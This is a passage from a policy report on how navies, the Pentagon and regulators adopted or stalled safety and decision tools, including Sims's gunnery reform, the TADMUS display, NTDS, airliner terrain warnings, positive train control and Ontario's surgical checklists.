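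In official comments on the reports, superiors called Sims a "crack-brain egotist" and accused him of falsifying evidence. He then wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt, an extraordinary step for a lieutenant. Roosevelt brought him home in late 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice.

Morison, who was Sims's son-in-law, tells this as the story of one rebel against the whole navy. Other accounts give the navy more credit. According to Leary, the captain of the training ship *Amphitrite* proposed a uniform system of gunnery instruction in March 1900, and the Bureau of Navigation issued an order based on it that September. Hone (2013), in *A WWI Naval Officer's Story*, adds that the commander of the Asiatic Fleet made sure Sims's papers reached Washington, and that Rear Admiral Henry Taylor, chief of the Bureau of Navigation, made sure Sims was appointed. The navy also already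 had an Inspector of Target Practice. Blackley (2023), in *Laying the Groundwork for Sims*, names Albert Niblack as the first and calls him a driving force behind the navy's modernisation.

### Which theory explains which step

| Step | What happened | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Invention and first American use | Scott devised the method and Sims copied it on his own ship | Change from below; copying a foreign navy |
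| Resistance | The bureaus ignored the reports, then called the method impossible | Culture; the bureau's stake in its own equipment |
| End of the deadlock | The president backed Sims | Posen's civilian and maverick |
| Appointment | Taylor put Sims in an existing post | Rosen's senior officers |
| Spread and survival | Ships competed for scores, and gunnery officers rose in rank | Competition within the service; Rosen's promotion paths |

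Posen's theory explains how the deadlock ended but not its timing, since the United States had not lost a war or come close to losing one. Roosevelt was interested in the navy and, as its Assistant Secretary, had admired Sims's earlier reports from Paris. He was president only because an assassin had killed William McKinley in September 1901, and another president might have had Sims disciplined for going over his superiors' heads.

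Rosen's theory better explains what followed. Morison says that after 1903 the gunnery officer became one of the most important people on a ship, and that promotion lists soon reflected this. These promotions came after the decision to adopt the method, so they can't have caused it, but they probably helped the navy keep improving its gunnery. Leary reports that by about 1920 ships relied mainly on a central director instead of leaving each pointer to aim. Scott's technique was losing importance, but the navy still had officers who had built careers on gunnery.

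A promotion path has to be open to more than one reformer. Roosevelt also gave Sims command of a battleship ahead of several more senior officers, and the U.S. Naval War College notes that this special treatment did not make him friends. Favouring one reformer does little to persuade other officers that the same work will advance their own careers.

Morison thought the resistance was cultural. He saw the navy as a society built around its weapons, whose members sensed that a new way of shooting would disrupt their way of life. It did change ship design, tactics and the standing of officers, and it turned the skilled pointer into a technician. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Training Ranges and Long Range Firing*, Sims asked whether the man at the gun should be a marksman who judges everything for himself or a pointer "whose sole duty is to aim as ordered". Intelligence analysts face a similar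 loss of standing when crowd forecasts compete with their judgement. But culture can't easily explain why the resistance gave way in 1902, and the bureau's wish to defend its own designs explains much of the same evidence.

Horowitz's theory has the same difficulty explaining the timing. New gears and sights cost little compared with a warship, so financial intensity was low and the obstacle must have been organisational. That fits a navy whose bureaus could block a change. But the navy's organisational capital can hardly have grown much between the bureau's refusal and Roosevelt's intervention. Competition between services doesn't explain the timing either, because the army was not trying to take over gunfire at sea.

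The navy had begun to improve its gunnery training before Roosevelt took office, so the naval strategist Alfred Mahan's view that no military service can reform itself is too strong, although Morison thought the case supported it. According to the Pritzker Military Museum & Library, a book by the historian Trent Hone argues that the navy created a sophisticated learning system in the early 1900s that led to repeated innovations. Roosevelt may therefore have sped up a reform that would have come anyway. Nobody can say how much later, but the bureau's reply to Sims suggests that the delay could have been long.

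### When a tool offers no new mission or career

Continuous-aim firing had advantages that most safety tools lack. Anyone could count the hits, the improvement appeared within months, and the technique made warships better at their main job. Getting a military to adopt a tool that prevents rare accidents is probably harder.

Posen's theory implies that civilians must push the military to adopt such a tool, but they rarely fear that accidents will lose a war. They need some other reason to act, as in 2003, when an order to cut accidents preceded the funding of Auto-GCAS. They also need a maverick within the military to tell them which device would reduce crashes, because they do not know this themselves.

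Rosen's theory is more discouraging, because few officers are promoted to general for looking after a warning system. Suppose a tool needs eight years of support and each person in the sponsoring post stays for two, so the tool must survive three changes of sponsor. If each successor has a 70 per cent chance of continuing to support it, the tool has a 34 per cent chance of lasting all eight years. If the successors have built their careers on the tool and each has a 95 per cent chance of supporting it, its chance of lasting rises to 86 per cent.

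But some tools don't need a promotion path once they are in service. Auto-GCAS runs by itself, so pilots can benefit from it without becoming specialists. A path matters more for a tool that needs its own trained staff, such as the Naval Tactical Data System, an early network of shipboard computers. The existing promotion path discourages crowd forecasting, because an analyst may damage her career by giving a number that later looks wrong.

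Rival services also have little reason to compete over a safety tool, because it does not win any of them a mission. Its supporters can try to present it as something the service already values, as Auto-GCAS's supporters did by stressing combat capability. This approach also suits a culture that puts combat ahead of safety.

Front-line users are likely to push least for tools that prevent rare disasters. Ukrainian drone crews could often see within minutes whether a tactic had worked. A squadron that flies 5,000 sorties a year, with one ground collision per 100,000 sorties, would have one crash every 20 years on average. Its pilots cannot tell from their own experience whether a collision-avoidance system saves lives, though they can easily tell whether it annoys them. Left to themselves, users will tend to choose tools that save them time or trouble every day.

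Horowitz's theory implies that a tool is easy to adopt if it is cheap and changes little about how people work. The theory fits Auto-GCAS poorly, because the Air Force could have afforded the system throughout the years that funding was delayed. It is better at explaining whether a military can adopt a tool than whether it makes adoption a priority. The theory fits the intelligence market better, because the software was cheap but using it properly would have changed how agencies judged their analysts.

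The navy did adopt safety devices during its gunnery reform. As crews tried to fire faster, explosions struck the turrets of four battleships between 1903 and 1907, and some officers wanted to abandon target practice. The navy instead added devices to clear burning gas from the guns and shutters to keep flames away from the ammunition below. Leary reports few accidents after these and other precautions. The devices created no new missions or careers, but they protected target practice, on which gunnery officers' standing now depended. The explosions were also too frequent and terrible to ignore. Organisations may therefore adopt a safety tool if it protects an activity that powerful people already care about.

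### Extending the theories to decision tools

These theories may not fit decision tools well, because they were meant for bigger changes. Rosen defined a major innovation as one that fundamentally alters how a combat arm operates or how it relates to other arms, a definition that Haelig says critics often find too narrow. Horowitz distinguished military innovations, which are whole systems for applying force, from "simpler changes". A drug alert or a crowd forecast meets neither definition. Adopting one usually threatens fewer people than adopting an aircraft carrier does, so the head of an office may be able to approve it without help from a president or a new generation of officers.

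The theories are also hard to prove wrong. Griffin complains that their supporters mostly present them as complementary, and Haelig recommends applying them piecemeal. Combining them may be realistic, but theories that can jointly explain any outcome predict little about a new tool. Making a prediction requires saying in advance who can block the tool and what would change that person's mind.

However, major and minor changes are easier to tell apart in hindsight. In 1900 continuous-aim firing consisted of a different gear ratio, a better telescope mounting and a practice target. It met determined resistance from the start, although its effects on tactics and ship design came later. Who benefits from a change also matters outside warfare, as Greenhalgh and colleagues found in health services.

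The long timescales transfer less well to AI oversight. *Innovation in the United States Air Force* (Grissom, Lee and Mueller, 2016) examines six cases and distinguishes immediate adaptation, short-cycle innovation and long-cycle innovation, which different parts of the service handle differently. The wait for a new generation of officers that Rosen describes applies most naturally to long-cycle innovation. A software tool that fits existing jobs should not take 20 years to adopt, and if it does, the lack of a promotion path is probably not the main reason.

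The theories are therefore most useful for working out who must agree to a decision tool and what those people stand to gain or lose. They are less useful when everyone agrees the tool is a good idea but no office has the money or the duty to run it. Continuous-aim firing largely avoided that problem because the changes were cheap and the navy already had an inspector to oversee the training.

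## Budgets and missing owners in defence acquisition

A tool can test well and have willing users and still go unused because no office has both the money and the duty to buy it. US defence research is prone to this problem because Congress funds research and equipment purchases separately. The US Navy began installing one aid for its air-defence officers, the Naval Tactical Data System, in ships in the 1960s, although most officers opposed it. Another aid, the TADMUS display, was popular with the officers who tried it but was still a prototype ten years after the disaster that prompted it.

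### How the money is divided

Congress votes defence money into separate accounts, and an office may spend each one only on the purpose Congress set. The procurement account pays for producing and installing equipment. Operation and maintenance pays for repairs, fuel and most training. The research account covers everything from basic science to engineering, and the Pentagon divides it into budget activities. The first five run roughly in order of maturity:

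| Budget activity | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Scientific understanding, with no particular product in mind |
| 2. Applied research | Using that understanding on a military problem |
| 3. Advanced technology development | Building prototypes and trying them out |
| 4. Advanced component development and prototypes | Testing prototypes in realistic conditions |
| 5. System development and demonstration | Engineering a product for production and service |

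The TADMUS display was funded under the second budget activity, applied research. Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, gives its funding line as 0602233N, in which "02" marks that activity. The U.S. Navy's *FY 2003 RDT&E,N Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2002) lists this line as "Human Systems Technology" and shows that it received $41.0 million for all its projects in 2001. The Navy paid for upgrades to Aegis, the combat system on many of its air-defence ships, from another line, in the fifth activity (U.S. Navy, *RDTEN Budget Item Justification*, 2003). The TADMUS researchers could therefore build and test a display but had no money to fit it into Aegis, and the office that did have money for Aegis upgrades was not obliged to spend it on this display.

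Technology readiness levels rate how mature a technology is, from 1 to 9. NASA devised the scale in the 1970s, and the Pentagon took it up around 2000 at the urging of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in a realistic or simulated setting, and at level 7 it works in an operational one, such as a ship at sea. At level 9, the technology has worked in real missions. The scale does not measure demand, so a tool can reach level 7 even if no office has asked for it.

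Officials call the gap between a working prototype and a funded programme the "valley of death". To cross it, a tool usually needs a formal requirement, a budget line for procurement and upkeep, and an office to manage it. A tool that has all three is called a program of record. A research office can't provide them by itself, and its funding normally stops when the research ends.

The budget calendar widens the gap. The US financial year starts on 1 October, and the services draft their requests more than a year ahead. Suppose a prototype passes its final test in June 2026. The request for financial year 2027 is already before Congress, and the services are finishing their requests for 2028. If the tool gets into the 2028 request, money can arrive in October 2027, 16 months after the test. If it just misses that request, the wait is 28 months. Meanwhile, the research team may break up, even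 if everyone involved wants the tool.

### The TADMUS display

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had reported a fighter descending towards the ship, although the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing. A congressional investigation suggested that stress had played a part. The Office of Naval Research, which funds the Navy's science, responded with the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) is the main report on the programme's decision-support display.

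Experienced officers made similar mistakes in the programme's early simulator tests. They confused one track (an aircraft or ship the crew is following) with another, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first judgement of a track whatever it did next. The researchers also studied how officers normally judge a situation. In 87 per cent of the exchanges they analysed, officers matched what they saw to a familiar pattern, and in 12 per cent they put together a story to explain evidence that did not fit.

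The designers built the display to support both habits and left the decision to the officers. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe its six modules:

- The track summary lists a track's speed, altitude, course and other data under clear labels, with the software's view of whether it is a threat.
- The track history plots where the track has been and how far its weapons and the ship's can reach, so that officers need not remember whether it was climbing.
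- The response manager shows the earliest and latest moments for each planned action, such as sending a warning, because officers under stress tended to leave steps out.
- The basis for assessment lists the evidence for and against a threat, and what an officer must assume to believe in one. It is meant to counter the tendency to ignore evidence against a first impression.
- The comparison to normal values shows whether the track's data fit a typical threat or a typical harmless aircraft.
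- The priority list ranks all the tracks that need attention, in case officers have become absorbed in one of them.

Morrison and colleagues tested the display on eight expert teams. Each was led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors for the commanding officer. Every team worked through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous aircraft, using the standard equipment in all four and adding the display in two. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

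With the display, teams identified more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks. They did no better at the late check, perhaps because the threats were obvious by then. They were significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time passing basic sensor data by voice. The display made no difference to how often they warned aircraft or pointed fire-control radar at them. Officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. Observers checked once a minute whether officers were looking at the display, and they were in 66 per cent of those checks.

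These are good results for a first test, which compared the display with equipment officers already used. But they are weaker evidence that the display would prevent another *Vincennes*. The defensive-action score measured responses to real threats, so a display that made officers quicker to act against every aircraft would also have scored well, while making mistaken attacks more likely. The officers thought the basis for assessment would help them avoid such attacks, but the published results don't show how many harmless aircraft teams attacked with and without the display. The developers also ran the test themselves, in a medium-fidelity simulator. The results justified a trial at sea but not yet a purchase for the whole fleet.

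### What reached ships and schools

After the 1996 study, the researchers added a map to the display and removed the comparison with normal values, which officers had not liked. Schmorrow (1998), in *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the new version against three targets. It met the target for user satisfaction but missed those for ease of use and for completing 90 per cent of tasks. All the participants said they enjoyed using it and thought it would be a significant step forward. The display still needed work, and a formal test on a ship was due in 1999.

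In June 1999 the researchers were still working on the programme's last experiment, which compared eight teams using the display and TADMUS training with eight teams using neither. Four teams had finished. Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that the display ran alongside the training simulator without exchanging data with it, and that role players covered up any discrepancies. The programme's papers from these years describe plans to use the display at sea but no installation. They do not prove that the Navy rejected the display or that no ship ever carried it.

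The programme's training methods got further. Johnston and colleagues report that researchers refined one of them, in which a crew reviews its own teamwork after an exercise, for instructors on ships. A separate advanced technology development programme paid for this work. The U.S. Navy funds advanced technology development to reduce technical risk before a new acquisition programme starts or an existing one takes over the technology. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris's *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* describes courseware that would make the lessons easier to move into schools and ships and take up less of the instructors' time. The Office of Naval Research later wrote that the training technologies had "revolutionized" the Navy's work, but it sponsored the programme, so its praise is weak evidence of how many crews used them.

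Training was easier to adopt because the Navy already ran schools with instructors and budgets, and a new course does not require changes to a combat system.

Jeffrey Morrison, one of the display's designers, also helped to design Knowledge Web, an information-sharing site that had no program of record. Rear Admiral Thomas Zelibor introduced it before the aircraft carrier USS *Carl Vinson* sailed in July 2001. According to Evidence Based Research's *Task Force 50 During Operation Enduring Freedom* (2006), officers used it in operations over Afghanistan that autumn, and morning briefings shrank from one or two hours to 30 to 45 minutes. The Pentagon office that commissioned this account promoted such networks, so it may be too favourable. The account does not describe the site as a descendant of TADMUS, but it does show that an admiral could introduce a decision tool without waiting for an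 acquisition office, at least when the tool was cheap and ran on a network the ships already had.

Another aid from the 1990s did reach Aegis ships. *Aegis Anti-Air Warfare Tactical Decision Aids*, by Sylvester, Konstanzer and colleagues, describes SEAWASP, a prototype that assesses how the atmosphere around a ship affects its radar. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory started work on it in 1993, and lessons from it led to a limited version across the Aegis fleet. The laboratory had worked on air defence since the 1970s and probably knew the Aegis office well. The Aegis programme was therefore open to some new decision aids, though one that calculates radar performance may have been easier to accept than one that changes how a captain judges threats.

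### The Naval Tactical Data System

The Naval Tactical Data System collected radar tracks from several ships, combined them by computer and showed every ship the same picture. Until then, sailors had plotted aircraft by hand and read out their positions over the radio. Exercises in the early 1950s had shown that this method could not cope with a massed attack by jets, a finding the Navy kept top secret.

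An informal survey found that about 19 in 20 line officers, who command ships and would use the system, opposed it. In 1962 some future captains of ships due to receive it visited the project office to say they would go to sea but would not turn it on. Boslaugh, in *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, explains that they feared a computer would give them orders and fire their missiles. Engineers also doubted that transistors and computer programs were mature enough. Boslaugh served in the project office and admires it, so he may give it too much credit.

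The office had little power at first. The Chief of Naval Operations' staff authorised the system in April 1956, and the Bureau of Ships, which developed ships' equipment, appointed a coordinator who could only make recommendations. Captain Cassidy, the bureau's head of electronics, had to sign every instruction to a laboratory or contractor. By late 1957 Cassidy had decided this was slowing the project, and he let the office issue its own instructions. Research money still had to pass through another official. Boslaugh's *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System* credits the project officer, Commander Edward Svendsen, with a rule that "he who controls the gold, makes the rules", and in 1958 Svendsen won control of the money too.

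The office then had authority over the system's whole life, from research and procurement to installation, maintenance and later improvements, so it did not have to hand a finished prototype to people who were new to the project. Svendsen kept its staff to six or fewer and asked them to stay for at least five years, so that they would not leave the difficult stages to successors. A second office, on the Chief of Naval Operations' staff, handled what the engineers could not, such as crews, schools, programming centres and the annual request to Congress. In 1958 one of its officers, Stanwood Foote, explained to a sceptical congressman why the Navy needed another computer by comparing a computer program to the roll in a player piano, and the Navy got the money.

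The project officers also tried to win over opponents. They had found that line officers usually became supporters once they understood what the system did and did not do. Partly for this reason, they put the main test site in San Diego, a navy town, where 77 line officers at one point worked on integration and testing. These officers used their experience at sea to improve the design. Testing on land also meant that early failures would not tie up a ship and embarrass the project in front of its critics. When critics complained that sailors could not maintain such complicated machines, the Navy trained a new kind of technician to do it (Boslaugh, *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System*).

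The first production contract covered 16 ships, including three aircraft carriers. Boslaugh's *Legacy of NTDS* reports that the Chief of Naval Operations intended the system for every combat ship, from guided missile frigates upwards, that had enough years of service left.

The office won this through senior support as well as persuasion. The Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Arleigh Burke, strongly supported the project, as did John Connally, who became Secretary of the Navy in 1961. They wanted it finished in five years instead of the usual thirteen. The angry captains would probably have lost their commands if they had refused to use the system, though the project staff did not tell them so.

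### How often DARPA projects find users

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky military research, from early computer networks to explainable AI. It does not buy equipment for the forces, so someone else has to take over its projects. In 2015 the GAO looked at 150 DARPA programmes that had finished successfully between 2010 and 2014 and tried to find out how many had been taken over. It concluded that DARPA had had some success but could not give a reliable rate, because DARPA defined and tracked these transitions inconsistently. Any single percentage for those years is therefore suspect.

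The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. A technology might move to another laboratory, a company or an acquisition programme, but only an acquisition programme puts it on a path to ordinary military use. Suppose that, of 100 projects, 30 move to other laboratories, 15 to companies and 15 to acquisition programmes. The success rate is 60 per cent if all these moves count, but 15 per cent if only moves to acquisition programmes do.

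The GAO also studied ten programmes closely and found four factors that helped. The two most important were military or commercial demand and a link to a subject of lasting interest to DARPA. The others were working closely with the future owner and meeting clear technical goals. Ten programmes are too few to separate the effects of these factors, since a service that wants a technology is also more likely to work closely with its developers. But the importance of demand suggests that a transition office would not help much with a tool nobody has asked for.

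DARPA's managers usually stay three to five years. The GAO found that the agency put radical invention ahead of getting inventions into use, and gave managers little training in the latter. This division of labour is reasonable if another office is looking for finished inventions. Otherwise, a manager can meet every technical goal and leave before anyone has agreed to use the result.

The Navy's Future Naval Capabilities programme, which began around 2000, tried to arrange the handover earlier. It asked researchers, acquisition offices and fleet representatives to agree in advance on what the researchers would deliver and who would take it. According to the U.S. Navy, a successor to the budget line that had paid for TADMUS supported this programme after a reorganisation in 2002. With such an agreement, the TADMUS researchers would have known early whether the Aegis office wanted their display.

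### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Pentagon began a large reform of how it buys equipment and software. In March it made a faster procedure the normal route for software, and in August it abolished the joint process for approving requirements, which critics had long called too slow. It also planned a reserve fund to pay for promising tools without waiting for the next budget. In November it announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace the officials who oversaw groups of programmes. Each would be responsible for a whole area of equipment and have more freedom to trade off cost, speed and performance and to move money between programmes. The annual defence act wrote the new role into law in December.

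In January 2026 the Pentagon put its main innovation offices, including DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, under a single chief technology officer. The services began reorganising their programme offices around the new executives.

A portfolio executive could be the owner that a tool like the TADMUS display lacks. Under the old system, an official who managed one radar or one missile had little reason to adopt a display that helped officers use all of the systems. An executive responsible for air defence as a whole has more reason to adopt it, and can pay for a small tool by delaying something else. The reserve fund could cover the 16 to 28 months in the earlier example.

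Congress still votes research, procurement and maintenance money separately. Since 2021, though, it has run an experiment that lets selected software programmes pay for development, purchase and upkeep from one budget activity. This suits software because, unlike a ship, it is never finished. A display aid would fit well, but it would first have to be selected for the experiment.

It is too early to know whether the reforms will get more prototypes into use. Finding out would require reliable figures from both before and after the reforms, and the GAO could not get them for DARPA. The reforms also put speed first, so an executive who must deliver weapons quickly may give a safety tool no higher priority than before.

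### Whether a missing owner is a cause or a sign

A missing owner can be what keeps a tool from being used, or it can be a sign that nobody wants the tool very much. Suppose ten finished tools stall without owners. If acquisition offices had to consider them all, they would fund three and turn down seven because they had better uses for the money. The missing owner therefore caused only three of the failures, but counting failed tools that had no owner doesn't distinguish those three from the other seven.

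The Naval Tactical Data System had high priority before it had a strong owner. The Chief of Naval Operations' staff authorised it in 1956 and funded it each year, although the project office did not get its full powers until 1958. The office was therefore partly a result of the system's priority, but it also had an effect of its own. The project was just as urgent in 1957, when Cassidy found that waiting for his signature was delaying it. Senior officers could demand a system in five years, but they could not write the training courses or settle arguments between contractors.

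Making a tool a priority is also not enough without workable technology. In October 1945 Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's wartime chief, asked three bureaus for automatic displays of radar information. For the next ten years, the bureaus' machines were too unreliable or needed too many parts.

TADMUS produced both training and a display, under the same sponsor and in response to the same disaster. The training, which schools and shipboard instructors could take over, got further towards adoption. This suggests that an owner matters even when priority is similar. But the training was also cheaper and needed no changes to Aegis, while the display was still missing its usability targets in 1998. Even an Aegis office willing to own the display could reasonably have declined it at that point.

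Auto-GCAS seems to have lacked a sponsor mainly because it was a low priority, since it found one once senior officials had an accident target to meet. It is harder to tell whether the same was true of the intelligence agencies' prediction market. IARPA's refusal to keep running the market left it without an owner, but a director who valued the forecasts could have given the job to someone else.

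In most of these cases, senior officials could have created an owner if they had wanted the tool enough. An owner matters most for tools that are expensive to install and maintain, and least for something like Knowledge Web. A research office can find out what is blocking a tool's adoption by offering to pay for installation and the first two years of upkeep. If an operating office accepts, the obstacle was money and responsibility. If every suitable office refuses, finding an owner is unlikely to help until the tool improves or somebody senior has a reason to want it.

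## Accidents, legal mandates and compliance

If no office wants to pay for a tool, a government can issue a mandate, which is a law, regulation or order that requires organisations to use it. Supporters then no longer have to persuade each manager, the organisation has to find the money, and a company that buys the tool isn't at a disadvantage, because its rivals must buy it too. Governments often act only after a disaster. US regulators ordered airlines to fit ground-proximity warnings after a crash in 1974, and Congress ordered railroads to install automatic braking after a collision in 2008. Both industries eventually complied. Hospitals in Ontario also reported that they followed a rule on surgical checklists, but deaths did not clearly fall.

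### Ground-proximity warning in airliners

The first ground proximity warning system used a radio altimeter to measure an airliner's height above the ground directly below. If that height shrank too fast, a voice warned the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) repeatedly urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, to require the device. The NTSB investigates US accidents but cannot order anyone to act on its findings. According to Washington Monthly (1979), the board in 1973 called the device "the single most effective means of preventing approach and landing accidents". The FAA replied that the system was not yet perfected and would cost $11,000 per aircraft.

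On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 descended too early through cloud on the way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Most airliners at the time had no ground-proximity warning system, as FAA's *Boeing 727-231* notes. Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA issued a rule requiring one.

The process began before the crash. The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, the text of the rule, dates the original proposal to 12 September, and the House Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee's *Oversight of FAA, ground proximity warning system* (1974) records a hearing on the subject six days later. The crash seems mainly to have shortened the timetable, because the final rule's deadline of 1 December 1975 gave airlines less time than the proposal had.

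Many airlines could not meet the deadline. Aviation Week (1975) reported in March that two manufacturers had each sold close to 1,200 systems, but by October the airlines' trade association expected only 78.5 per cent of its members' aircraft to be ready and warned that the rest would be grounded. The FAA issued an amendment that month, also titled *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, that let airlines apply for up to six more months. All the major airlines had complied by the end of 1976, according to an FAA chronology quoted by the blog Get the Flick (2007).

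The rushed timetable probably made the early systems less useful. The FAA issued its rule before it had finished a technical standard for the equipment, and at first crews got needless warnings on as many as one approach in ten. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20* (1981) reports that, as a result, pilots learned to check their instruments before acting on a warning. Boeing found that pilots took 5 to 15 seconds, or longer, to respond to a pull-up warning, while people normally respond to a critical warning in 1 to 4 seconds.

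The same document describes two crashes in which the alarm worked. Near Pensacola, Florida, in 1978, the warning sounded for nine seconds while the crew kept descending. The flight engineer then switched it off, wrongly thinking he had been ordered to, and the aircraft hit the water. On Tenerife in 1980, a crew had five seconds' warning of a ridge and tried to turn away, although an immediate climb would have cleared it. The NTSB examined the procedures of 12 airlines and found that only five both required an immediate pull-up and explained how to do it. The mandate had put the device in the cockpit but had not ensured that pilots would obey it.

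Because the warning system measured height straight down, it also gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet with a working system hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. By then engineers were developing a terrain-aware version. Like Auto-GCAS in fighters, it compares the aircraft's position with a digital map, but it warns the crew instead of taking control. The FAA issued a rule requiring it in March 2000, with a final compliance deadline of March 2005.

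The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) puts the benefits for airlines at $494 million and the costs at $151 million. Nearly half of the airline fleet already met the new standard because the large airlines had volunteered to install the system, so the rule mattered most for smaller operators and business aircraft. Groups representing private aviation argued for voluntary installation, but the FAA answered that many owners do not act voluntarily. It let small aircraft carry a simpler version, which saved their owners over $200 million. It also exempted crop-dusters, because they fly so low that the alarm would sound constantly.

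### How much safer airliners became

The FAA credits the two generations of warning system with helping to cut ground collisions from one in every 3 million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. Learmount's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall* reports figures from Don Bateman, the engineer who invented both systems. For large jets registered in North America and western Europe, the risk fell by a factor of 100 after 1975, to one in 93 million flights. In the rest of the world it was one in 16 million, and in many parts of Asia, South America and Africa it had not changed since 1975.

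Even Bateman, who worked for a manufacturer of the equipment, attributed only part of the difference between regions to compulsory warnings. Richer countries also have better radar coverage and airports. An Airbus analysis described by the Flight Safety Foundation found that the rate of collisions with the ground fell sevenfold between 1997 and 2017, largely because of modern cockpit displays that improved navigation and the warnings.

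The evidence for the terrain-aware version is more direct. Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, reports that no US-registered aeroplane fitted with it had flown into the ground. The FAA had counted six US airline crashes in the ten years to 1995 that the new system would have prevented but the best existing one would not have. By May 2006 the airlines' flying with the new system amounted to about five years with the whole fleet equipped. At the old rate they would have had about three such crashes in that time, and the chance of having none by luck would be about 5 per cent.

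Regulators can mandate a safety tool after a disaster only if the tool is ready. Engineers had been working since the mid-1950s on a device to prevent mid-air collisions, which pilots wanted in the cockpit while controllers wanted it on the ground. When an airliner and a private plane collided over San Diego in 1978, no finished system existed, and the FAA did not expect one until the mid-1980s. In August 1986, a similar collision over Cerritos, California, killed at least 80 people. By then a system appeared to be ready, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reports that the FAA announced within weeks that it would order airlines to install it.

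### Positive train control

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train that is about to hit another train, take a curve too fast, enter a track where people are working or run through a switch in the wrong position. NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) traces the case for this system to a 1969 collision of two commuter trains in Darien, Connecticut, which killed four people and injured 43.

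The board's first recommendation, in 1970, asked the regulator only to "study the feasibility" of automatic control at places where passenger trains meet other trains, according to the text quoted in Railway Age. The board often says that it called for the technology for 50 years, which somewhat overstates that first request. It kept finding crashes that such a system would have stopped. NTSB (2021) counts 154 of them up to 2019, and the magazine Trains reports 305 deaths.

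On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required positive train control by 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain hazardous materials. The Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* recounts that Congress later moved the deadline to 2018 and let railroads ask for more time after that. In December 2017 an Amtrak train crashed south of Seattle on a new route that did not yet have the system, and three people died.

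Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was operating on all 57,536 route miles the law covered. The job took 12 years partly because trains often run on other companies' tracks, so the equipment of 41 railroads had to work together. Nearly 100 organisations were involved, according to Luczak's *100% PTC*.

The railroads had a reasonable argument against the mandate, because the system cost them more than $10 billion. KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag* reports that preventable crashes caused 298 deaths, 6,763 injuries and nearly $385 million in damage between 1969 and 2017. That is about 6 deaths, 140 injuries and $8 million in damage a year. If a death is valued at $10 million and an injury at $200,000, the harm comes to about $100 million a year, and the system would take a century to pay for itself even with no running costs. This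 calculation leaves out some possible benefits, such as preventing a toxic spill in a city, which could kill far more people than any of these crashes did. Still, the case for the mandate is much weaker than the case for terrain warnings in airliners, where the benefits were three times the costs.

The effect on accident rates is also hard to see. Main-line collisions fell by 91 per cent between 1975 and 2018, before automatic braking could have had most of its effect. The Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* reports that main-line accidents were about 37 per cent below their 2005 level, but many main-line accidents come from broken track or equipment, which automatic braking does not prevent. A better measure would be the number of crashes since 2020 that the system is meant to prevent. The NTSB found about three of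 these a year over the previous 50 years, so several years without one would be good evidence that the system works.

### Surgical checklists in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and checking that antibiotics were given before the first cut. It is also meant to get the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses to talk to each other. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell by 47 per cent, from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications by 36 per cent. The United Kingdom and Canada then made checklists compulsory, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*.

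Starting in July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals introduced the checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change, and the complication rate barely changed.

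The Ontario study leaves open whether the checklist reduced deaths, although people often cite it as proof that the checklist did nothing. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. If the measured fall of 8.5 per cent was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months. But the study does rule out a fall close to 47 per cent, and the gap has three main explanations.

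One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the work. A completed form doesn't show whether anyone stopped to listen, and researchers who watched operations in Colorado found poor compliance. If the checklist cuts deaths by 20 per cent when a team uses it properly, and half of Ontario's teams did so, deaths would fall by 10 per cent overall. That is close to the measured figure, and a study of this size would usually fail to detect it.

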